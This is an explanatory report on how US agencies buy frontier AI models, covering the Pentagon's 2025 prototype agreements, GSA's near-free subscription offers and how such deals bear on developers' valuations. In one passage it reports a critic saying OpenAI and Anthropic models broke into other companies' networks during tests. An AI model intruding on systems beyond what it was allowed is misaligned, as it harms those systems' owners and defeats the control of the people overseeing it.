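# Government contracts with frontier AI developers, and how they relate to the companies' valuations

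## How governments buy AI models and how investors value the companies

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, analyze documents, produce software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Governments have become customers since 2025. Civil servants use the models for office work under subscriptions that can cost an agency as little as a dollar, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) runs them on classified networks.

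Some people look to procurement contracts to keep government use of AI safe and accountable, since few other documents specify what an agency may do with a model. Others suspect that developers agree to what governments want because they have to justify valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Judging these common claims takes some knowledge of procurement law and of how investors value a company that loses money.

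### How a model reaches an agency

By default, US agencies buy AI models through an ordinary procurement contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing. An agency publishes what it wants, companies bid, and the agency chooses by criteria it has already announced. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* gives the usual reasons for requiring competition: better goods at lower prices, less cost growth, more innovation, and public trust that merit decides who wins. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, or to a specialized federal court. This process takes time. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) records that companies new to defense work complain about slow awards, intellectual property terms, and having to build an accounting system that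 only the government requires.

The Pentagon's direct deals with frontier developers began differently, as other transaction agreements, meaning transactions other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Congress first allowed such deals in 1989 for one defense research agency, and later extended the authority to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. The relevant provision is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It defines prototypes broadly, to include a proof of concept and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes," so a chatbot already on sale to the public can count as a prototype once the military tries it on a new job.

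The Pentagon must also meet one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional defense contractor" or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor
- somebody other than the federal government pays at least a third of the cost
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement

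An AI company usually meets the first condition easily. Even Microsoft counts as nontraditional in GAO's list of the largest recipients, with $1.7 billion in commitments over four years.

These agreements are fast mostly because officials can skip steps that other contracts require. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists exemptions from rules on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing. Officials don't have to issue a formal request for proposals and can choose a company based on short white papers and oral presentations. Space Force officials told GAO that this cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five. Ethics and national security rules still apply, and officials must still use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable." But losing companies have fewer places to challenge an award, because GAO generally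 declines protests over these agreements and the courts have jurisdiction only in some cases.

For AI, the more important omission is the standard contract language. GAO describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper." Agencies often put standard clauses back in since, as a legal commentary on Mondaq observes, reusing a clause is easier than drafting one. But they don't have to, so a Pentagon official and a company's lawyers can negotiate terms such as whether the military may use a model for surveillance, in a document that outsiders may never see. The Intercept had to sue to obtain some 400 pages of paperwork on the Pentagon's deals with four developers, and the government had heavily redacted many of them (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

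Congressional oversight of prototype agreements depends on their size. For an agreement of more than $100 million and up to $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that using one is essential to the project's success. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees, 30 days ahead, only if the agreement exceeds $500 million. The agreements of up to $200 million that it gave four developers in 2025 fall in the lower range. GAO has a right to examine the records of companies that receive more than $5 million. That right does not cover a company that signed no other agreement with audit access in the previous year, so a company new to government work may avoid the audit entirely. The contracting office can also waive the right if it first explains the waiver to Congress.

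The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition track, and a month later President Trump ordered a general preference for them in defense buying. But the law still ties them to research or prototypes, as MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) points out.

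Prototype contracts attract companies because they can lead to production contracts. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the company completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon may award it a production contract with no new competition, even if the original request for proposals never mentioned one. (The Pentagon's own regulation, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, is stricter and calls for evidence that the original solicitation and agreement provided for a follow-on.) For example, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton received up to $96 million without competition under this exception to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners.

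Nobody really knows how often a prototype leads to production in this way. GAO checked 48 standard production contracts that the Pentagon had reported as successors to prototypes and found that only seven were. Of 18 weapons programs that GAO examined, two planned to use the no-competition route. Ten were moving to standard contracts instead, which officials said give them a better view of a contractor's costs. These programs build missiles and satellites, but one of the two that planned to use the no-competition route was a software-heavy Space Force project, whose officials thought software was better suited to it. An AI developer may therefore have a better chance of reaching production than a missile maker, but production isn't guaranteed.

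Civilian agencies have an easier way to buy, through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. A vendor agrees on terms once under GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule*, a long-term, governmentwide contract, and any agency can then order from its catalog. xAI's products became available to every federal department when the company announced its place on the schedule in July 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. Under a newer program called OneGov, GSA negotiates for the whole government and advertises discounts of 70 to 90 percent. A vendor earns nothing from a listing until an agency places an order. Agencies with free licenses may still have to pay for usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a September 2026 deal that cut the license fee from $15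 per user per month to nothing but still charges half the normal rate for usage.

Agencies can also get a model as part of another company's product. From November 2024, Anthropic supplied its model Claude to government users through the data-analysis contractor Palantir and the cloud company Amazon Web Services, according to *OpenAI given $200 million contract with Department of Defense* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025). The Pentagon has also been building commercial models into platforms it already runs, including the Maven Smart System, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. Buying through a contractor is convenient because the contractor already holds the security approvals and the contract, but it makes accountability less clear. The agency has a contract with the intermediary, which has a separate one with the developer, and any limits on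 use have to carry over from one contract to the other. Public spending records may show only the intermediary.

Some agreements involve no purchase. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, such as exploring uses of AI in public services or sharing research. Usually neither side pays the other, and neither could enforce the memorandum in court. The developer gets a public announcement, which can make the agreement look much like a contract, and access to officials. The government gets access to the developer's staff and perhaps its models.

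### Ceilings, commitments and payments

Headlines about government contracts nearly always quote the ceiling value, the most that the government may spend. The obligation is smaller and more informative. USAspending's *Federal Spending Guide* (2023) defines it as a promise to spend funds. An agency incurs an obligation when it signs a contract or places an order that requires it to pay, and it can later reduce the amount. The outlay is the money that leaves the Treasury.

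An agreement's announced value can far exceed the amount the government has obligated. On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI "with a value of $200,000,000." The same notice listed $1,999,998, about one percent of that value, as obligated at signing. *HQ08832590012*, the agreement's page on the commercial tracking service HigherGov, still showed about $2.0 million in obligations in a record last modified in March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year and raised the award's potential value, as entered in the database, by one dollar.

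OpenAI may have earned more than $2 million from the military, since that record could omit classified work, purchases through Microsoft and separate later awards. A small first commitment is also normal. On the same day, the Air Force announced a $2.18 billion ceiling for new cockpit electronics in training aircraft and obligated under $9 million of it. Sometimes the government never spends the rest. The Army signed an agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets worth up to $21.9 billion, but scaled the program back after technical trouble and had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025. A ceiling is best read as permission to spend, so adding up ceilings greatly overstates a developer's government business.

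### Control after the sale

Agencies and developers bargain over more than price, because developers usually keep control of a frontier model after they sell access to it. When a customer installs a copy of a traditional program, the maker has little practical say over it afterwards. A frontier model usually stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner, and the customer sends it requests over a network. The developer can swap in a new version, log what users ask, block a user or a category of request, or cut off service. How the developer trains the model also affects which requests it refuses. Developers can therefore sometimes use technical means, without going to court, to enforce a use restriction, which is a contract term that forbids certain uses even when they are lawful.

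Much of that control weakens on a classified network. The model runs on computers cut off from the public internet, and most of the developer's staff may not see what users do with it. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. Developers have looked for ways to keep some control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in February 2026 that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack," a set of layered safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). A contract amendment from the same day provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units. Engineers on site can see more than engineers in San Francisco, but their job under the amendment is to help the military use the system, not to police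 it.

A military commander who plans an operation around a model does not want the supplier to alter it or switch it off partway through, and replacing a model takes time. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Six months later, officials were still moving classified work to other models and hoped to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Such a long delay gives a developer bargaining power while its model is in use. It also gives the government a reason to settle the terms of use before it depends on the model, and to keep more than one supplier.

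### How investors price a developer

A young company that spends more than it earns relies on funding rounds, in which investors buy newly issued shares. Suppose a fictional developer, Larkspur, has 90 million shares, and investors pay $2 billion for 10 million new ones, or $200 a share. At that price, all 100 million shares are worth $20 billion. This is called the post-money valuation because it includes the new cash. The valuation of the whole company is based on the price a few investors agreed to pay, on one occasion, for a tenth of it.

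To judge whether the valuation is reasonable, investors divide it by revenue to get the revenue multiple. Larkspur took in $100 million last month, which multiplied by twelve gives a run-rate revenue of $1.2 billion. Its revenue over the past twelve months was only $800 million, because the company was smaller for most of that time. Larkspur is therefore valued at about 17 times its run-rate revenue, or 25 times its revenue over the past year. Both multiples are correct, but a comparison between companies means little unless it uses the same measure of revenue for each.

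Suppose Larkspur announces a two-year Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling, but the Pentagon has committed only $2 million. That commitment averages $1 million a year, which would add about $17 million to the company's valuation at the multiple of 17. An investor who counted the whole ceiling as revenue would use $100 million a year and add $1.7 billion.

Larkspur also has large expenses. It must pay to train a new model before the model earns anything, pay for the computing behind each answer to a customer, and commit to data-center capacity years in advance. If the company spends $3 billion a year, it loses $1.8 billion, and the $2 billion it just raised will last about thirteen months. It must then go back to investors, who will ask how fast revenue has grown and how long the growth can continue. If they will pay only 10 times run-rate revenue by then, Larkspur needs a run rate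 of $2 billion, two thirds more than today, just to keep its valuation. A lower valuation would hurt earlier investors and employees who hold shares, and it could deter lenders. Selling shares to the public raises new money but does not end the pressure, since the share price then changes every trading day.

### How a government deal can affect a valuation

The most obvious effect of government contracts is direct revenue, which has been small for the largest developers. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). If the Pentagon had spent the contract's full $200 million ceiling within a year, it would have added 2 percent to that revenue. The $2 million it committed at signing equaled 0.02 percent. Other companies depend far more on government. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's businesses,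 mainly SpaceX, had won more than $38 billion in US government contracts over the years.

A government contract may also reassure other customers. A bank or an allied government that worries about security can take some comfort from the Pentagon's vetting of a product, and the work a company does to pass one security review makes the next one easier. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because customers seldom explain why they bought and a private company's price changes only when it raises money or arranges a share sale. These events are often months apart, and in between the company may also have released a new model and doubled its revenue. Military work can also put people off, including some of the engineers a developer most wants to keep.

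Government contracts may also bring political favor or protection. A company that officials rely on may hope for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centers, or diplomatic help in foreign markets. These hopes are rarely written down, but the contracts do record access to officials. The Intercept found an information-sharing provision in all four of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, under which the developers comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI and may receive briefings on its future plans. They also supply forecasts of the risks that coming models will bring. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls it a conflict of interest to let companies report on the dangers of their own products. The reason given in the contracts is that the developers know what is coming next and the Pentagon wants to avoid surprises. That is a fair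 reason, but Khlaaf's objection still stands, because a supplier that helps its customer decide what to worry about and what to buy has an advantage that obligation figures don't include. The provision does not show that the companies received favors in return.

Closeness to a government also exposes a company to retaliation. In June 2025, after Musk attacked the president's budget bill, Trump threatened to cancel all the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk responded by suggesting he would retire the Dragon capsule, NASA's main means of carrying astronauts to and from the International Space Station. xAI still won a Pentagon award the following month, perhaps because each side needed the other. Anthropic had less leverage, and its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 ended, by Fortune's account, with the apparent cancellation of its contracts across the federal government.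 A company can lose much more than its contracts in such a fight, since the same government regulates it and can scare away its other customers. A developer that earns very little from an agency may therefore still lose a lot by refusing its terms, especially if it has to raise money again within the year.

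## The Pentagon's four prototype agreements of July 2025

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon committed about $2 million to each of four frontier developers, under agreements that the press mostly reported as worth $200 million apiece. The money hardly mattered to companies of this size, and the working relationship was more important. Engineers and military officials brief each other, run exercises together and adapt the models to military work. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to extend the agreements to classified networks and fell out with Anthropic over the terms.

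The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is in charge of spreading AI through the armed forces, signed agreements with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each is a prototype other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling and a two-year term, which in OpenAI's case includes an extension.

### The awards

A day after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, a CDAO official said more such partnerships were coming, according to DefenseScoop. CDAO (2025) announced all four agreements on July 14 and said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas." In an agentic workflow, a model carries out a series of steps with little prompting, such as searching several databases, comparing the results and drafting a report. The office mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems but listed no projects.

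xAI is hard to find in the spending data. The July contract notices list Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a company called AIQ Phase LLC, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* (2025) repeats those three names without mentioning xAI. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed, since CDAO named exactly four developers and the other three account for the other three agreements.

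It is also hard to tell whom the four companies beat. HigherGov's procurement data list the awards as fully and openly competed but give the number of bidders as "not applicable." Their classification as competed could matter if the Pentagon later wants to award a production contract without a new competition.

CDAO presented the speed of the awards as proof that defense buying can keep up with new technology. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the office had checked that the models were safe for military use, a defense official replied with a passage about leveraging "technology and talent" that closely matched the press release. AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) noted that xAI had just apologized for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, Heidy Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment normally take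 much longer than these awards did, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing.

The Pentagon can reasonably answer that a prototype agreement exists to find out whether something works, so most of the testing should come afterwards. But it was already putting the technology into service while trying it out. In the same announcement, the CDAO described generative models that it was already supplying to combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) and embedding in platforms such as Maven.

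The companies described their work in mild terms. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI said it would help the Pentagon improve administration, including health care for service members and their families, the handling of data on purchasing programs, and "proactive cyber defense." When it launched its government business, OpenAI cited a pilot in which ChatGPT saved Pennsylvania state employees about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. xAI promised faster government services and help with unsolved scientific problems, as quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. Google's head of federal sales talked about "enterprise systems." Anthropic was more direct about national security and mentioned the Claude Gov models it offers to government customers. In its one-paragraph notices, the Pentagon said all four companies would work on both warfighting and enterprise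 problems.

### The lawsuit over the documents

For more than a year, the public had little beyond these statements. That changed in September 2026 through a lawsuit that The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The 400-odd pages include documents from the original agreements and later amendments, among them one covering OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. The government had not yet produced the equivalent documents for the other companies.

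Some of the documents the Pentagon released may not be the final versions. The request covered only signed, final documents and explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the released pages is marked as a draft. Yet the Pentagon and OpenAI both say that an amendment asking for models with "minimal refusal rates" was a draft that OpenAI rejected. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes how the government's account changed. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. Within days the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but didn't say when. A Pentagon official who had promised to explain the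 mix-up stopped answering.

The terms of the later amendments are less certain than the original 2025 terms, at least until the government releases the replacement. The Intercept found much of the same 2025 language in all four companies' agreements, and neither the Pentagon nor the companies have disputed it.

### What the agreements require

The stated purpose is broad enough to cover almost any military task. The companies are to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," in areas that run from logistics to intelligence and warfighting. OpenAI's description, which talked about health care and paperwork, doesn't conflict with that purpose, but anyone who read only that description would have had a poor idea of what the company had signed.

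Much of the visible text is about exchanging information. The Pentagon may share its plans for adopting AI, benchmark datasets for military uses, and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats," meant to inform how the companies develop and release their technology.

The benchmark data may be the most valuable of these to an engineer. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with known answers. Suppose military analysts have labeled a thousand aerial photographs by the type of vehicle in each. A developer with that set can measure how often its model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, then train the model to do better. Developers have plenty of tests for programming and mathematics, but they can't easily build one like this without the military's help.

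In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, how other customers use them and where the technology is heading. Some of these briefings are classified. Google agreed to report on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and to lead several seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to each stage of an imagined crisis.

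Khlaaf objects to the quality of the developers' risk forecasts as well as to the conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also doubts that the developers should design safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' networks during tests. The public learned of those break-ins because the companies disclosed them, which is some evidence in their favor. Khlaaf would rather rely on independent assessments.

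This contact is supposed to change the models themselves. The Pentagon used the same wording in all four agreements, hoping for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Unlike with an ordinary software subscription, the company tries a model on a military problem, officials report where it fails, and the company adjusts it and tries again.

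### Use terms, data rights and termination

The public knows much less about the terms that would settle a dispute, such as the limits on use. In June 2025 OpenAI said that all uses under its award had to be consistent with its usage policies, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but The Intercept's reporting quotes no such clause from the original agreements. If OpenAI's agreement contains one, its strength would depend on whether it fixed the policies as they stood at signing or followed later changes, and developers do change their policies. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025. OpenAI now says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It announced those limits with its classified deployment in 2026, so we can infer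 little from them about what it signed in 2025.

Data rights are another gap. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) explains that the Pentagon wants AI systems it can modify and upgrade after it buys them, for instance to make sure that new training data does no harm. Developers, however, regard the inner workings of their models as their most valuable property. The article calls the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring these rights "conflicted." The Intercept quotes nothing that shows whether Google can sell a model improved with the Pentagon's benchmark data to a bank or another country's army, or whether the Pentagon can take the results of the prototype work to a competitor.

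The released text also does not quote a termination clause. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's "$200 million contract," but the text does not show how much notice the Pentagon had to give, what reasons it needed or whether it owed the company anything. These terms affect each side's bargaining power. A developer that can leave on 30 days' notice is in a much stronger position than one that must supply its model until the term ends.

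The government cites military secrecy and the companies' confidential business information as reasons for its redactions. Later versions of the agreements add deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, so the public can see that the work grew but not what the Pentagon added. The visible text does not link any prototype to a particular operation. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a list of the military's unsolved intelligence problems could help its enemies. If the redacted passages include termination or audit terms, it is harder to see why those would need the same protection.

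### How much the Pentagon has committed

The Pentagon made the other three companies the same opening commitment as OpenAI, whose total has since risen by a dollar.

| Developer | Party to the agreement | Start date | Amount obligated | HigherGov record last modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 16, 2025 | $1,999,999 | March 31, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | July 15, 2025 | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |
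| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | July 15, 2025 | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |
| xAI (apparently) | AIQ Phase LLC | July 15, 2025 | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |

The four sums, about $2 million each, total about $8 million, or 1 percent of the agreements' combined $800 million ceiling. Because they are identical, they look like a standard opening payment rather than a price worked out for particular projects. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year, or about $2 million an hour.

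These figures don't show how much the Pentagon had committed by late 2026. Three of the four records date from a month after signing, and the most recent, OpenAI's, stops in March. The Pentagon had amended OpenAI's agreement in February to cover classified networks, a large expansion of the work, but the public total had barely moved. Either the money for the expansion is recorded elsewhere, possibly in classified accounts, or OpenAI took on the extra work for almost no additional committed funding. Washington Technology reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, so later spending could also be recorded under separate entries.

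The military signed at least one separate agreement with OpenAI, a one-year deal in October 2025 for "AI platform training" at US Cyber Command, its cyberwarfare branch. Cyber Command obligated the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. That is 75 percent more than the committed part of the supposed $200 million deal, but hardly anyone noticed it. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson blames this partly on how the government publishes such deals. Other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending, the main public spending site. An older database did list them, but in February 2026 it began redirecting visitors to a new site, where they need an account to see the Cyber Command agreement. The official data also contain errors that anybody could have planted. To expose this flaw, a security researcher inserted two fictitious $1 subawards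 to OpenAI, which were still there when Poulson wrote.

### Safer use or more capable weapons

People who have read the same clauses disagree about whether such close collaboration is good. The case in favor is that it helps developers find and fix a model's errors. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarize intercepted messages, and the model fills a gap with a place name that appears in none of them. An engineer who knows how the analyst uses the summary can test for that error and train the model to leave gaps alone, while one who has seen only office workers use the model may never think to do so. Tabletop exercises can expose similar misunderstandings before anyone's life depends on them. OpenAI takes roughly this view. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's tools support legitimate work such as cyber defense, and that it would keep working closely with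 the Pentagon to see that the military deploys them responsibly. After the February 2026 deal, OpenAI also welcomed a planned working group of developers, cloud companies and military officials to discuss privacy and new capabilities.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, describes engineers as "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Labeled photographs that teach a model not to mistake a bus for a troop carrier also make it better at finding troop carriers. Better identification protects bystanders in strikes the military would have carried out anyway, but it could get more people killed if its speed and accuracy lead commanders to strike more often. An engineer who works only on accuracy has no influence over which of these happens.

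Goodfriend also argues that the agreements cast doubt on the companies' public limits, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after agreeing to work on "autonomous systems." This argument is weaker than it sounds, because "autonomous systems" could mean a supply drone or a program that patches software, and a company can help with those and still refuse to let a model decide whom to shoot. But the phrase could also cover weapons, and the unredacted text does not rule them out.

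The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, according to The Intercept, that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification." According to Poulson, the models ran in Palantir's Maven system. Anthropic had been supplying Claude through Palantir since 2024, so this use may be unrelated to the prototype agreement. Still, it leaves much less doubt about what the Pentagon wants from "military decision making."

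Whether the engineers make this safer depends largely on what they can do when they see a problem. The Intercept quotes passages in which the companies advise, teach, forecast and refine, but no clause that lets them inspect how a unit uses a model or obliges a commander to act on a warning. Without such powers, an engineer's knowledge of the mission protects people only when the military already agrees with the engineer, so on this evidence the critics have the stronger argument. The redacted text could contain those powers. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section headed "System Oversight," but the government redacted everything under that heading. None of the released Google or xAI documents has a section with that heading.

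## Near-free AI subscriptions for US civilian agencies

Civilian agencies were offered far lower prices than the Pentagon. In August and September 2025, the same four developers offered their models to the whole federal government for a dollar or less through the OneGov program, run by the General Services Administration (GSA). OpenAI and Anthropic have since started charging for usage, so agencies whose staff got used to nearly free chatbots now have to budget for them.

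### The 2025 offers

OpenAI made the first of these offers. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any participating agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, for $1 for a year. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described the price as "essentially no cost." That description is fair, given that the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* put the government's previous contract price at $191 per user per year.

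Anthropic followed within a week with an offer that also covered Congress and the courts (GSA, 2025). Google and xAI then each offered a slightly lower price.

| Developer | Product | Price in 2025 | Length announced | GSA's listed offer, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | $1 (reports differ on the unit) | One year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
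| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The last column comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title reflects the agency's new habit of calling AI "super intelligence."

Anthropic's price is the only one with a real conflict between sources over the unit. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported $1 per agency in 2025. A year later, FedScoop's K. Sophie Will reported $1 per user in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). A purchase guide from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, mentions a nominal fee of $1 for "all eligible participating branches," which doesn't make the unit clear. An agency with 50,000 users would have paid either $1 or $50,000. Even $50,000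 is far less than the $9.6 million that 50,000 ChatGPT accounts would have cost at the old contract price.

Sources also gave different end dates for Google's offer. GSA (2025) described it as valid through 2026, but Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* advertised the price only until September 30, 2026. An agency planning its next budget could easily have used the wrong date.

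### When the first offers ran out

By the summer of 2026, agencies expected the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers all to end on September 30. On September 10, GSA announced a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI. It halves the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill usage, waives the license fee and requires no minimum spending. OpenAI also opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments.

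Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, then agreed to a similar deal with a 40 percent discount. Google has kept its original price through two short extensions. The second appeared on GSA's website on November 17, two days after the first expired (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026). xAI's longer offer has not yet ended.

Anthropic's renewal is the surprising one, because the Trump administration told agencies to stop using its products in February 2026, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That order clearly did not end Anthropic's civilian business. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, found that the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid even while it fought the Pentagon in court. FedScoop has reported that the Department of Health and Human Services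 gave Anthropic a sole-source (noncompetitive) award.

Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, that weekly users of Claude for Government have grown eightfold since February, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown twentyfold in a year. Both comparisons start from a low point, because the government had just turned against the company in February and the $1 offer had barely begun a year before the report. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying user numbers. Still, it could not have reported this growth under a lasting government-wide ban.

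GSA also began charging for USAi, its own platform for trying models from several developers. Agencies used it for free until September 2026, according to Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026). They now pay a platform fee plus usage costs.

### Why a developer would charge a dollar

None of the four companies has published what these offers cost it. But every answer from a model uses computing power, and a dollar cannot pay for a year of answers to thousands of employees. The companies must have expected to gain something other than the fee.

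GSA describes the offers as trials. Laura Stanton, who then ran its purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition, and that paying by usage was "the next logical step." Software companies have long used free trials the same way. Once employees rely on a tool, they complain if it is taken away, and a manager will find the money to keep it.

Tools that employees build on a model are harder to give up than the habit of using it. According to Google Cloud, Google's package lets employees create their own AI agents and search their organization's documents. Suppose the staff of a licensing office build 200 agents that read applications and check them against the office's records. If the office leaves Google, it has to rebuild and retest those agents elsewhere and reconnect them to the records, which could cost more than it saves by switching.

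Low prices may also speed up security reviews. Officials have to approve a cloud service's security before their agency can use it, usually with the help of FedRAMP, the government's authorization program for cloud products. Sources told FedScoop that the prices seemed meant to push officials to approve tools faster. An official who delays a nearly free tool that the administration has publicly promoted has to explain why. Once a company has its approvals, it can sell paid products under them. xAI's announcement advertised an "upgrade path" from the $0.42 offer to enterprise subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and military security levels.

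Finally, the government is a useful reference customer. In its October announcement, Anthropic described a trial in which Utah gave its programming tool, Claude Code, to 34 developers in ten state agencies. After four weeks, 71 percent of them (about 24 people) reported saving at least 20 hours. These self-reported estimates, from a small trial with no comparison group, are weak evidence of the tool's effect on productivity, but they may well persuade another state's technology director.

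### What the bill could become

A hypothetical agency with 20,000 ChatGPT users would have paid $1 in total for their accounts in 2025. At the monthly license fee of $15 per account, which OpenAI has since waived, the same accounts would cost $3.6 million a year.

Under the new deal, an agency's bill depends on how its employees use their accounts. Suppose 19,000 employees ask an occasional question and use $4 worth of tokens a month at standard rates, while 1,000 programmers and analysts run agents that use $500 worth each. With OpenAI's 50 percent discount, the occasional users cost the agency $456,000 a year and the heavy users cost it $3 million, so 5 percent of employees account for 87 percent of the bill. If the discount ends in December 2028 and nothing else changes, the annual total doubles from about $3.5 million to $6.9 million. If OpenAI also brought back the license fee, the total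 would reach $10.5 million.

Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester whom Wilkinson quotes, warns companies about this pattern, in which a few "power users" turn successful adoption into a budgeting problem. Gartner, another research firm, complains that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. In its price list, GSA tells agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. That is sensible advice, but an agency that follows it strictly may ration the tool for the employees who get the most out of it.

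The licenses OpenAI gives away are worth little to it today but could be worth a lot later. According to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), OpenAI says that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT and that the new deal extends access to about 23 million people. At $15 a month, a million licenses would bring in $180 million a year, or 1.8 percent of the company's run-rate revenue in June 2025, and 23 million would bring in $4.1 billion. OpenAI won't sell licenses to all 23 million people, but an investor who expects it to sell to a fair share of them can justify a higher valuation.

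GSA counts the discounts as savings, which it puts at about $1.4 billion across its AI agreements. Roughly 3.5 million federal employees gained access, so the savings come to $400 per employee, about twice the old contract price of a year's ChatGPT account. Many of those employees would never have had an account at full price, so much of the $1.4 billion is probably money that agencies would not have spent.

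### Whether agencies can leave

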